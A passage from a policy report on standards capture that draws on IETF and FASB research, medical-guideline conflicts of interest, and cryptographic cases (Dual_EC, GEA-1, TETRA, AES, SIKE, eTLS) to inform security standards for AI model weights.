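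Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation lengthened the process for standards by 7.8 days relative to non-standards documents. For a 30-point rise, that is about eight months, compared with an average of 774 days for a standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved contested proposals off the standards track. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were inventing most of the new products.

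Replacing company engineers with academics might not have shortened the delay. The commercial share is a stand-in for how much money depends on the outcome, and that money would still have been at stake. In the main estimate, having an academic or non-profit author widened the gap between standards and other papers by just over five months. Simcoe suggests that such authors are less able or less willing to trade concessions. The evidence for this extra delay is weaker than the evidence on commercial participation, because within single working groups it shrank to about three months and could have been due to chance.

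Slower standards are also not necessarily worse. In earlier drafts, Simcoe found that later authors cited slow standards more often, which could mean that debate improved those standards or that people argue longer about important ones. Delay is still a risk for model weights, though, because thieves can take advantage of the months before a standard appears.

### Former employers and the content of a standard

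In accounting, researchers have measured the content of standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which has up to seven members, writes the accounting rules for American companies. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) examined 149 draft standards that the FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 and the careers of all 39 people who served on it in that period.

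Allen and Ramanna focused on the conflict between reliability and relevance, which accountants have long recognised. Recording a building at the price the company paid gives a reliable figure that an auditor can check. Recording it at its estimated current market value, known as fair value, gives a figure that is more relevant to an investor but easier to manipulate. Auditors fear lawsuits over unreliable figures, so Allen and Ramanna expected former auditors on the board to favour reliability. They expected members from investment banking and investment management to favour relevance.

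To avoid relying on their own opinion, the researchers scored the drafts using 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. Each letter's score was one minus the fraction of the letter that came before its first complaint about reduced reliability. A complaint at word 100 of a 1,000-word letter scored 0.9, and a letter with no such complaint scored zero. They scored remarks about increased relevance in the same way.

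Boards with more members from finance proposed standards that auditors considered less reliable and more relevant. A one-standard-deviation rise in the finance share was associated with scores about 74% above the average for reduced reliability and 73% above the average for increased relevance. The averages were low, at 0.07 and 0.04, because most letters mentioned neither. Leaving out any one board member did not overturn the result. Two experienced research assistants who did not know the study's purpose scored the drafts separately, and their scores showed the same pattern. However, their scoring guide relied on whether a draft used fair value, so their scores were partly a count of fair-value rules.

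The main tests did not support the prediction about former auditors. This result is fragile, because in some tests the expected effect appeared once Allen and Ramanna excluded one or the other of two members. The board had only 39 members between 1973 and 2007, so a single member can affect the results.

The bigger difficulty is that people from finance joined the board as the financial industry was growing in importance. None had served until about the mid-1990s, but by 2007 they held two of the seven seats. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that the industry's growth could have changed who got onto the board, which then proposed fair-value rules. The members' proposals may therefore reflect outside pressure as well as their own views. The same board also issued many drafts, so the 149 drafts give far fewer than 149 independent comparisons.

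The study's record of members' previous jobs is its most useful detail for AI, because a rule that excludes people whom AI companies currently pay would still admit an engineer who left one last month. That engineer may know which controls are practical, but may also share the company's view of which ones are worth having. Even if members' careers did affect the content of standards, that would not prove capture, since more relevant accounts can serve investors well.

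### Financial ties in medicine

Medical committees decide whether to recommend a drug or device, and researchers can compare the decisions of members who take money from manufacturers with those of members who do not. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 such studies and calculated relative risks. A relative risk of 1.26 means that documents whose authors had financial ties made favourable recommendations 26% more often than documents whose authors had none. If 50 of every 100 guidelines without ties recommended a product, 63 of every 100 with ties would do so.

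| Type of document | Number analysed | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | All of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Guidelines are the closest match to a technical standard, since a panel writes them and practitioners follow them. Favourable recommendations were an estimated 26% more common in guidelines with financial ties, with a confidence interval for the ratio of 0.93 to 1.69, where 1 means no difference. Roughly, the data fit reasonably well with any effect between a 7% decrease and a 69% increase. Most of that range lies above 1, so the result doesn't show that ties are harmless, but it doesn't establish the 26% increase either. *How to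 recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites this interval when it calls the influence of conflicts on recommendations uncertain.

The sample of 86 guidelines is small. If the estimate stayed at 1.26, about 140 guidelines would be enough to raise the lower end of the interval above 1. The interval for all four types combined already excludes 1, but Nejstgaard and colleagues decided on that calculation after planning the study, and it mixes committee decisions with editorials by one or two people.

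The other weakness, which more data would not fix, is that something besides money could explain the results. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents could have differed in ways other than their authors' finances, such as which drugs they covered and for which patients. An expert may also take a company's money because she already thinks well of its product.

Specialists who receive no company money may also have interests that affect their recommendations. One study in the review looked at 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening and found that those with radiologists among their authors recommended routine screening about twice as often. The interval for this ratio is wide, from 0.92 to 4.77, so the evidence is weak, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say it is uncertain whether non-financial interests matter. A similar case in AI security would be a panel of professional testers that recommends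 more testing.

Some medical organisations also limit conflicts of interest on the panels that write their guidelines. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared what organisations said about their panels with what their guidelines disclosed. Of 41 organisations that required a majority of members to be free of conflicts, 25 had produced a guideline in which most members declared ties to industry. This count excludes undeclared ties, and a 2019 review cited in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* found that 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts they did not disclose. If an AI panel had a quota for independent experts, somebody outside the panel would therefore need to check members' income and enforce the quota.

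### Panels that differ only in their members

None of these researchers compared security standards written by randomly selected panels. The hidden names at the IETF come closest to an experiment, but chance affected only which authors' names readers could see, not who was on the committees. A direct test would randomly draw members from one pool of qualified people, with company staff on some panels and only independent experts on others, and give every panel the same threat model and deadline.

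Such a test would have to be very large to detect a modest effect. Suppose independent panels left out an important safeguard half the time, and company panels did so 26% more often (63% of the time), the same ratio as for medical guidelines. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 220 panels of each kind, which is more than anyone will convene on model weights.

Randomising by security control would be cheaper. An organiser could form a small group to write a requirement for each of the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 that Mitch and colleagues examined, and choose by lottery which groups include company staff. With 63 requirements from groups with company staff and 63 from groups without, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as one set being weak half the time and the other about three-quarters of the time. Assessors would need to judge how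 well each requirement stops an attacker and what it costs to follow, without knowing who wrote it, because a long list of strict clauses can look impressive but protect very little.

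## Encryption standards drafted in secret and in the open

Encryption standards can be tested more directly than through assessors' scores, because mathematicians can try to break a cipher and anyone can check whether they succeeded. Very different groups have written these standards over the past fifty years. The standards can be compared by who wrote each design, who could inspect it before adoption, and who stood to gain if it was weak.

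The first American encryption standard was the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s. NIST's predecessor adapted it from an IBM cipher with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also intercepts other people's. The NSA changed some of the cipher's internal tables without explanation and pressed for a key of only 56 bits. In the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), Steve Lipner of Microsoft noted that the new tables protected DES against a method of attack that academic cryptographers discovered only much later. The short key, however, made DES weaker. For years, outsiders couldn't tell which of the NSA's changes had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it.

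### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the number behind a secret key can work out the key. A computer collects a little physical randomness and uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long sequence of numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal number, called its state, and uses it to compute an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

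In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC). It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. A computer can calculate *sP* from *s* quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *sP* when the numbers are 256 bits long.

The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out how the generator uses them. If its current state is *t*, it does the following:

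1. It computes *tQ*, takes the point's horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the remaining 240.
2. It computes *tP* and keeps that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P = dQ*. This is easy to arrange, since one can pick *Q* and *d* first and calculate *P* from them. The attack then takes three steps:

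1. The attacker sees one output and tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. The equation of the curve supplies the other coordinate, which gives *tQ*.
2. The attacker multiplies this point by *d*. Since *d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP*, the result is *tP*.
3. The horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the next state, from which the attacker can compute all later outputs.

The attacker never has to find *t*. Somebody without *d* can't take the second step, so the back door is useless to them.

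Such an attacker could exploit TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, because a server sends some random values unencrypted at the start of a connection and uses others to create secret keys. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several co-workers tested the attack on four software libraries. They didn't know the real *d*, so they replaced the standard's points with their own. On a small cluster of 16 processors, breaking a connection took at most about two and a half seconds with one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and 64 minutes with another. With Microsoft's library, it took up to three hours if the attacker had recorded only one connection.

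### Two committees and one supplier

The NSA supplied Dual_EC to X9, a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to write standards for the American financial industry. X9 began its standard on random numbers in 1998 and added Dual_EC to the draft in 2003. Outsiders had to pay for ANSI's standards, and John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, later said that public review of them was "not very public". NIST prepared its own standard in parallel, with nearly the same text. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop in July 2004, and none of the workshop documents named its designer.

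That October, Kelsey asked Johnson where *Q* came from. In emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that one could also have generated *Q* by an open method, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That private key opens the back door. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood the significance at the time.

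Two other committee members, employees of Certicom, a company with patents on elliptic-curve encryption, had discovered the attack by January 2005. They filed a patent application covering both the back door and a way to avoid it, but apparently didn't report the problem to ANSI. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it later that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that existing devices already used them. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to and certified only products that used the NSA's points.

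The generator also had a visible flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that its outputs were biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The obvious fix was to output fewer bits in each round. This would also have closed the back door, because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST accepted the NSA's assurance that the fix was unnecessary and published the standard in June.

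International approval added no real check. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an ISO draft on random numbers that did not contain Dual_EC. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached 153 pages based on X9's draft. ISO used those pages as the basis for a new draft, and the standard it published in 2005 included Dual_EC.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and another reviewer recruited for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, explained how this could happen without bad faith at NIST. NIST then had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff, and its few cryptographers concentrated on the generators they understood. Committees that work by compromise often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined backer. NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement afterwards, but it adopted too much of X9's text. NIST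 staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed the design had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise a design that could have one.

### From the 2007 warning to NIST's reforms

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the possible back door at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. In November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number *d*, and kept the generator. Such evidence would have been hard to find, because knowing *d* leaves no trace in the points.

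NIST had also revised the standard that March to add an extra update of the state after each request. The official purpose was to protect the latest output if someone stole the state. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the back door in the original version was hard to use against software that mixed in additional data at each request, and the extra update removed this difficulty. Project Bullrun's researchers worked out only in 2014 that the update had been added later.

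By then most academic cryptographers had long assumed that nobody used such a slow and biased generator. But more than 50 certified products contained it, and RSA Security had made it the default in BSAFE. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption and influence standards. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default. Within days of the September reports, NIST had advised against using Dual_EC. It removed the generator from a draft revised standard in April 2014.

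Dual_EC nearly meets the full test for standards capture, lacking only proof that the NSA kept *d*. Critics asked for protections that the final text lacked, the emails link the omission to the NSA, and users ended up with weaker security. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it. His account doesn't explain the instruction to Johnson or the reported payment to RSA Security. Felten thought a back door highly likely. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit.

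One party's back door can become another's. Felten warned in his review that the option to use other points would let a malicious insider at a manufacturer plant a new pair. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which used Dual_EC with its own *Q* in some firewalls, disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in them. Outside researchers showed that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* three years earlier, which would have let anyone who knew the matching number decrypt customers' traffic.

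The 2014 review had seven outside members, including employees of Google, Microsoft and Visa. Each wrote a separate report because federal advisory committee law barred a joint one. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology used these reports to recommend that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, suggested a team of about 40 and at least two cryptographers for each standard. Ellen Richey of Visa doubted that volunteers could read everything NIST published, and proposed that NIST pay independent reviewers for important or suspect proposals.

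NIST issued its new rules in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977, after two rounds of public comment. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) lists nine guiding principles in them, including transparency, openness and balance. NIST promised to review the document at least every five years. It had already told the 2014 panel that it would acknowledge all the NSA's contributions in the standards themselves. Until then, readers often could not tell who had written what. These reforms deal mainly with openness and competence. They did not remove the NSA from the process, and at the time of the review the law still required NIST to consult it.

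### Ciphers that outsiders could not read

Anyone could at least read the text of Dual_EC. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, kept several of its ciphers secret. In 1998 its Security Algorithms Group of Experts designed GEA-1 to encrypt GPRS, an early form of mobile internet access. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the project. ETSI published an account of the work, *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998), but not the cipher itself.

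GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key should need up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. No one published an attack for 23 years, until *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) described one that takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly 17 million times fewer. The cipher combines three registers, each holding a string of bits that it updates by a fixed rule. Two registers hold 64 bits between them, but the way GEA-1 loads the key lets them start in only 2⁴⁰ different states. The attack exploits this and requires 44.5 GiB of memory and 65 known bits of the stream that the cipher mixes with the message.

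Beierle and colleagues concluded that the designers had created the weakness intentionally. They generated a million random alternatives and, as XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored* recounts, none came close to being as weak. ETSI told the news site Motherboard that export regulations had limited the strength of GEA-1. Governments used such rules to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and manufacturers wanted one product they could sell everywhere. This explains why ETSI would choose a cipher with 40 bits of security, but not why it had a 64-bit key, which hid the limit from phone users and network operators.

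Secrecy also hid flaws that may have been unintentional. Beierle and colleagues found no similar sign of deliberate weakness in the successor cipher, GEA-2, but still broke it in about 2⁴⁵ steps. That attack is harder to carry out because it requires 1,600 bytes of known keystream. Once the designs were public, other specialists could study them too, and Amzaleg and Dinur soon published improved attacks.

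TETRA, another ETSI standard, covers radios for police forces and other critical services. It dates from the mid-1990s, and its four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all have 80-bit keys. According to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see the ciphers. Three Dutch security researchers, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, recovered them from a radio. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), they showed that TEA1 cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits before it encrypts anything, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) lists this as one of five vulnerabilities the researchers found in TETRA, which is used in more than 100 countries.

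ETSI's representatives again pointed to export rules and objected to the term "back door". The researchers found no such cut in TEA2, which ETSI reserved for European police and emergency services, so ETSI's experts could evidently avoid this weakness when their customers were European governments. Some people with access to TEA1 must have known about the cut, but for more than 25 years none of them publicly warned its users.

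*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that ETSI decided to publish the ciphers only after the Dutch team had reverse-engineered them. Other parts of the system remained hidden. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, reported that the same researchers had examined an additional layer of encryption for TETRA radios and found that it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The underlying cipher was AES, which cryptographers have attacked in public for over 25 years, but that scrutiny did not protect users because an unpublished step around the cipher discarded most of the key.

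### Designs offered up for attack

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, came from a competition that NIST opened in 1997 to replace DES. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, explain their choices, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and let everyone use the winning cipher without royalties. In 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates from universities and from companies such as IBM and Deutsche Telekom.

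The entrants then attacked one another's ciphers. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, Magenta, at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found a serious weakness almost at once. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and asked for another round of attacks and speed tests. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. With a 128-bit key, Rijndael scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. The best attacks at the time worked against only seven, so users could see how much safety margin remained. NIST made Rijndael a standard in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

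Every team in this competition wanted to win, and several had employers who would have profited from the prestige. A team could improve its chances by exposing a flaw in a rival's cipher, so self-interest motivated much of the review. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" among NIST's cryptographic standards. Preneel also favoured competitions, though he warned in his report for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that they are expensive and that NIST could not run one for every standard.

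NIST used the same approach in 2016 when it asked for encryption methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was one of 69 first-round candidates. Its team included researchers from universities, Microsoft and Amazon. In July 2022 NIST selected its first methods for standardisation and kept SIKE for further study. Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack based on a theorem from 1997. It recovered a key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and the method never became a standard. Earlier that year Ward Beullens, then at IBM, had broken one version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

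Public review was slow here too. Researchers had published the idea behind SIKE in 2011, and specialists took eleven years to find the attack that broke it. If NIST had chosen a few years earlier, it could have standardized a broken method. The competition's advantage was that NIST took its time and that the people who found the flaw were free to publish it. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. Standards bodies now disagree about this precaution.

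### What openness adds to expertise

| Design | Who wrote it | Who could inspect it before adoption | Who gained from a weakness | When outsiders found the main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | The NSA, through X9 and NIST | Committee members, then the public for a few weeks | The NSA | About a year after adoption |
| GEA-1 | ETSI's expert group | People with confidential access | Governments that intercept foreign traffic | 23 years after its design |
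| TEA1 | Experts working for ETSI | People with confidential access | Governments that intercept foreign traffic | More than 25 years after its design |
| AES | Two Belgian cryptographers | Anyone | Nobody in the contest, and rivals gained by exposing flaws | No practical attack so far |
| SIKE | A team from universities and companies | Anyone | Nobody in the contest, and rivals gained by exposing flaws | Before adoption |

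Skilled people wrote all five designs. In the two ETSI cases, expertise probably made the problem worse, because it takes skill to make a cipher that provides 40 bits of security look as though it provides 64. The NSA's cryptographers did not depend on the companies that would use NIST's standards, so a rule that kept industry employees off the drafting panel would not have excluded them. Anyone who wants independent experts to write AI security standards therefore has to ask about their ties to governments as well as to AI companies, and let other people check their work regardless of those ties.

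Publication alone was also not enough to keep out a flawed algorithm. Outsiders reported Dual_EC's bias before NIST adopted it and the possible back door about a year later, yet NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013 and did not remove it from the draft revision until April 2014. Designers of AES candidates had to persuade a sceptical audience that their algorithms were safe, whereas critics of Dual_EC had to prove that someone held a secret number. A body that writes rules for model weights could follow the AES approach by removing any exception or value that its sponsor does not justify in public.

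These cases are better evidence about governments than about industry. In each closed case, an intelligence interest is the most plausible motive for the weakness, and companies mostly went along with it. RSA Security reportedly took the NSA's money, and radio manufacturers kept TETRA's ciphers confidential. The same motive could affect a government's advice on the two AI assets differently. A government wants to keep the weights of its own country's best models away from foreign spies, so its advice on protecting them is likely to be sincere. But it may also want to read what people type into those models, so its advice on protecting inference data needs more checking.

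It would be a mistake to calculate a failure rate from this record, because it may leave out many sound secret ciphers. Researchers can count every broken candidate in an open competition, but they see a secret cipher only if someone leaks, extracts or declassifies it, and they are more likely to study one they already suspect. Some secret designs hold up well. The NSA developed Skipjack in secret for telephones whose keys the government could recover. After the agency declassified it in 1998, academics found attacks on 31 of its 32 rounds but no practical attack on the whole cipher.

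This objection applies less to the timing of discovery. Open competitions may well produce more reported failures, but Magenta, Rainbow and SIKE failed before they were adopted in any standard. GEA-1 and TEA1 failed after decades of use, and nobody outside knows who had exploited the flaws to eavesdrop. Even if most secret ciphers were sound, their users could not have told which were weak.

### Publishing a cipher and protecting a data centre

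A harder objection is that a data centre has many secrets that are harder to replace than a cipher's key, such as its floor plan, the guards' routine and the thresholds at which alarms go off. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key, which its owner can replace quickly if it leaks. Data centres are also harder to test. Anyone can attack a cipher at home without harming its users, but attacking a working data centre is a crime without the owner's permission and risky even with it. Because fewer people can try, a year without a reported break would be weaker evidence of security than it was for Rijndael.

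A standard leaves out much of what an attacker would want to know. It might require two people to approve access to the weights without naming the two people, or require cameras on every door without listing their blind spots. RAND's published list of ways to steal weights doesn't identify any company's weaknesses. Drafters can usually publish the threat model, the requirements, the reasons for them and the objections they rejected, and keep the details of each site in a confidential file.

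Some of the protections are also similar enough to ciphers to be tested by open attack. An organiser could publish a design for attestation, or for the software through which staff access the weights, set up a test system containing worthless weights, and pay whoever extracts them. Such a contest would test much of what protects the weights from a remote intruder, but not guards or hiring checks.

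Details that must stay secret have to be reviewed in confidence, which can fail, as it did with TETRA. People outside ETSI could read TEA1 if they promised not to disclose it, so their access did not help the police forces that bought the radios. A confidential reviewer of a data centre needs at least the right to publish a verdict, even without the evidence, and should not depend on the company under review for the job. Somebody should also check each claim that a detail must stay secret. The NSA classified the way it generated Dual_EC's points, although Lipner observed in his report for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that it could have used a secure method and made that method public.

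## TLS 1.3: two standards bodies, two versions of one protocol

In 2018 two standards bodies published versions of TLS two months apart and made opposite decisions about one of its protections. TLS encrypts most web traffic, including the prompts people send to AI services, though an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of each message. The IETF removed the key exchange methods that rely on a fixed server key, while ETSI put one back for companies that want to monitor their own networks. Few other cases come as close to a matched comparison of standards bodies with different members.

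### How a connection gets its key

Before a browser and a server can encrypt their traffic, they must agree on a shared secret over a line that other people may be tapping. Under the older version, TLS 1.2, many servers used RSA key exchange. The browser generated a random secret and encrypted it with the server's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key could decrypt it. But if an eavesdropper recorded the whole connection and the private key leaked years later, the eavesdropper could decrypt the secret and then everything else.

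TLS 1.3 normally uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Like Dual_EC_DRBG, the exchange uses an elliptic curve and relies on the difficulty of recovering a number *a* from the point *aP* when *P* is public.

1. The browser picks a random number *a* and sends *aP*.
2. The server picks a random number *b* and sends *bP*.
3. The browser calculates *a*(*bP*) and the server calculates *b*(*aP*). Both get *abP*, and they derive the connection's encryption keys from it.

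An eavesdropper sees only *aP* and *bP*. The server also signs the exchange with a long-term key to prove its identity, and someone who later steals that key can impersonate the server. But both sides delete *a* and *b* after each session, so the thief can't decrypt recordings of earlier sessions, a property called forward secrecy.

If the server keeps the same *b* for every connection, the company can copy *b* to a monitoring device, which takes *aP* from a recording and multiplies it by *b* to get *abP*. The device can decrypt traffic as it passes or months later, and it doesn't need to be between the browser and the server. A thief with a copy of *b* and some recordings can do the same. If a server handles a million connections a day and keeps *b* for a year, one theft exposes up to 365 million connections, compared with one if the server uses a new *b* each time.

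### What the banks wanted

The IETF working group dropped RSA key exchange early in its work on TLS 1.3. Academic cryptographers tested the drafts as they appeared. They had found many of the flaws in earlier versions of TLS only after those versions were published. One team used an automated proof tool to show that a planned addition to the tenth draft would have let an attacker impersonate a client, and the working group changed the design.

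In September 2016, when the group was on draft 15, Andrew Kennedy asked it to delay its final review until it had adopted a workable way to decrypt traffic. He worked for BITS, a division of an association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies. He wrote that almost all of them ran TLS inside their own networks. They decrypted copies of the traffic to look for malware, fraud and data leaks, and to trace faults. The law also requires them to keep retrievable records of what brokers and some other employees write. In a later message, Kennedy added that firing an employee who evades record-keeping doesn't help, because the bank still lacks the record it must keep.

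Kennedy objected to each alternative. Monitoring software on every computer would be under the control of the employees the bank has to watch. A device that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic midway slows it down and can fail. The server could export the temporary keys for connections, but a busy server would have to export all of them, since nobody knows in advance which connection will matter.

The objection to exporting keys seems the weakest. At 300 bytes per connection, a year of keys for a million connections a day would take about 110 gigabytes, probably far less than the recorded traffic, and the bank could delete old keys on a schedule. Changing the server software and matching keys to recordings quickly would be harder than storing the keys. Kennedy gave no figures for the cost of any option, so the group had little to weigh against the loss of forward secrecy.

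Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer at Royal Holloway, University of London, refused outright, saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and had removed RSA about a dozen drafts earlier. Hannes Tschofenig suggested that the banks' way of monitoring might never have been sound. Hugo Krawczyk, whose research shaped the new key exchange, said that anyone who didn't want forward secrecy could choose not to use it.

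The banks had some support outside finance. Ackermann (2016), who worked at a health insurer, wrote in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that his organisation had not wanted to spend millions on networks for tracing faults, but had learned from hard experience that it needed them. When another participant asked to hear from more people who run networks, Rich Salz replied that they only had to join a mailing list. That was true, but a bank's network staff have little reason to follow a protocol's drafts for years before a draft threatens their equipment.

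Supporters of monitoring then proposed a fixed Diffie-Hellman key to the IETF itself. IP-Watch's *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* reports that the IETF decided at a meeting in London to keep third-party listeners out. BITS responded with a press release accusing the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks".

### ETSI restores the fixed key

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. In October, ETSI published *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018), which specified a variant called eTLS, or "enterprise TLS". A middlebox is a network device that inspects or filters traffic between the two ends of a connection. Belyavsky (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, quoted the two changes ETSI made to the key exchange: the server uses a fixed key pair, and its certificate carries a notice that eTLS is in use. An ordinary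 browser can connect without software changes, but it won't alert the user to eTLS unless it has been programmed to check for the notice.

The IETF protested to ETSI that using "TLS" in the name of ETSI's protocol would confuse people about the security of both protocols. It had understood from earlier letters that ETSI would not do this. Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, proposed that browsers refuse to connect to servers with fixed keys. Popov (2018) noted that operators could get around this by omitting the notice, which ETSI allowed in "some essential circumstances". An operator whose connections kept failing might well claim that exception. Gillmor's draft expired without becoming a standard.

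Tony Arcieri pointed out a different flaw, in a message quoted in Williams's reply (2018). A device with the fixed key could resume connections it had decrypted and pose as the client. In a bank, a machine meant only to read customers' instructions could then send its own. Arcieri argued that a monitoring system should put only the confidentiality of traffic at risk.

In March 2019, ETSI dropped "TLS" from the variant's name and renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019). The renamed variant kept the fixed key.

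There seem to be no public figures on how many companies use the variant, and outsiders can't easily count them because it runs mostly inside private networks. ETSI published a successor, *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)*, in June 2026, so some demand evidently remains. This is little evidence of how widely the variant is used, since a committee can revise a specification that few companies use. In QSETS, the server calculates its supposedly random secrets from a long-lived seed and data from each connection, so a device with the seed can recalculate them.

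Kennedy had also warned that banks could not stay on TLS 1.2 for ever, and he was probably right. The iTnews article *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that in late 2026 the NSA urged organisations to upgrade, partly because the IETF specifies its new protections against quantum computers only for TLS 1.3.

### Different members and different assignments

The differences between the two texts match the interests of each body's members. Browser makers and cloud companies, which were prominent in the IETF group, control one end of the connections they care about and can record what they need there, so they lose little from forward secrecy. A bank loses more because it runs software from many suppliers and has already bought equipment that decrypts copies of the traffic.

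However, the groups also had different assignments. ETSI's committee set out to write a protocol for middleboxes, so the protocol had to let them read the traffic. The IETF group was designing for the whole internet, where the same ability would help spies and criminals. If the two groups had swapped members but kept their assignments, ETSI might still have published a standard with a fixed key, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of membership. It's also closer to a contest between two industries, one of which had most of the academics on its side, than to one between independent experts and industry, because many of the IETF's engineers worked for companies too.

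The fixed key alone doesn't meet the test for standards capture either. It served a real operational need, and a bank that monitors its own internal traffic and tells its employees may harm nobody outside the bank. In two of the three layouts in ETSI's 2026 document, one end of the connection is outside the company, and ordinary TLS 1.3 protects the traffic between that end and the edge of the company's network.

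The option to leave out the notice is more suspicious, because it removes a protection for the people under surveillance and a middlebox can decrypt just as well with the notice. ETSI said in 2026 that the notice is sometimes unsuitable and that operators can inform the other side by other means, but it leaves those means outside the specification. Minutes showing who asked for the option, and why, would help settle whether this was capture.

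An AI company could make the banks' argument about prompts that travel between its own servers. The argument would be weaker where the company controls the software at both ends, because it could record a suspicious prompt on the server that processes it and wouldn't need a key that decrypts everyone's traffic.

### The dispute over ML-KEM

Forward secrecy does not protect recorded connections from quantum computers. A large enough one could work out *a* from *aP*, so someone who records a connection today might decrypt it in ten or twenty years. The IETF is therefore adding ML-KEM, a method based on problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). The browser sends a fresh public key, and the server uses it to send back a secret that only the browser can recover.

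Most engineers want to run ML-KEM alongside a conventional Diffie-Hellman exchange and mix the two secrets. According to LWN, a properly built hybrid stays secure as long as either part does. Engineers hesitate to rely on a young method alone because it may fail as SIKE did, when an ordinary computer broke it after eleven years of public study. The IESG, which approves IETF documents, has approved hybrids for TLS as a proposed standard.

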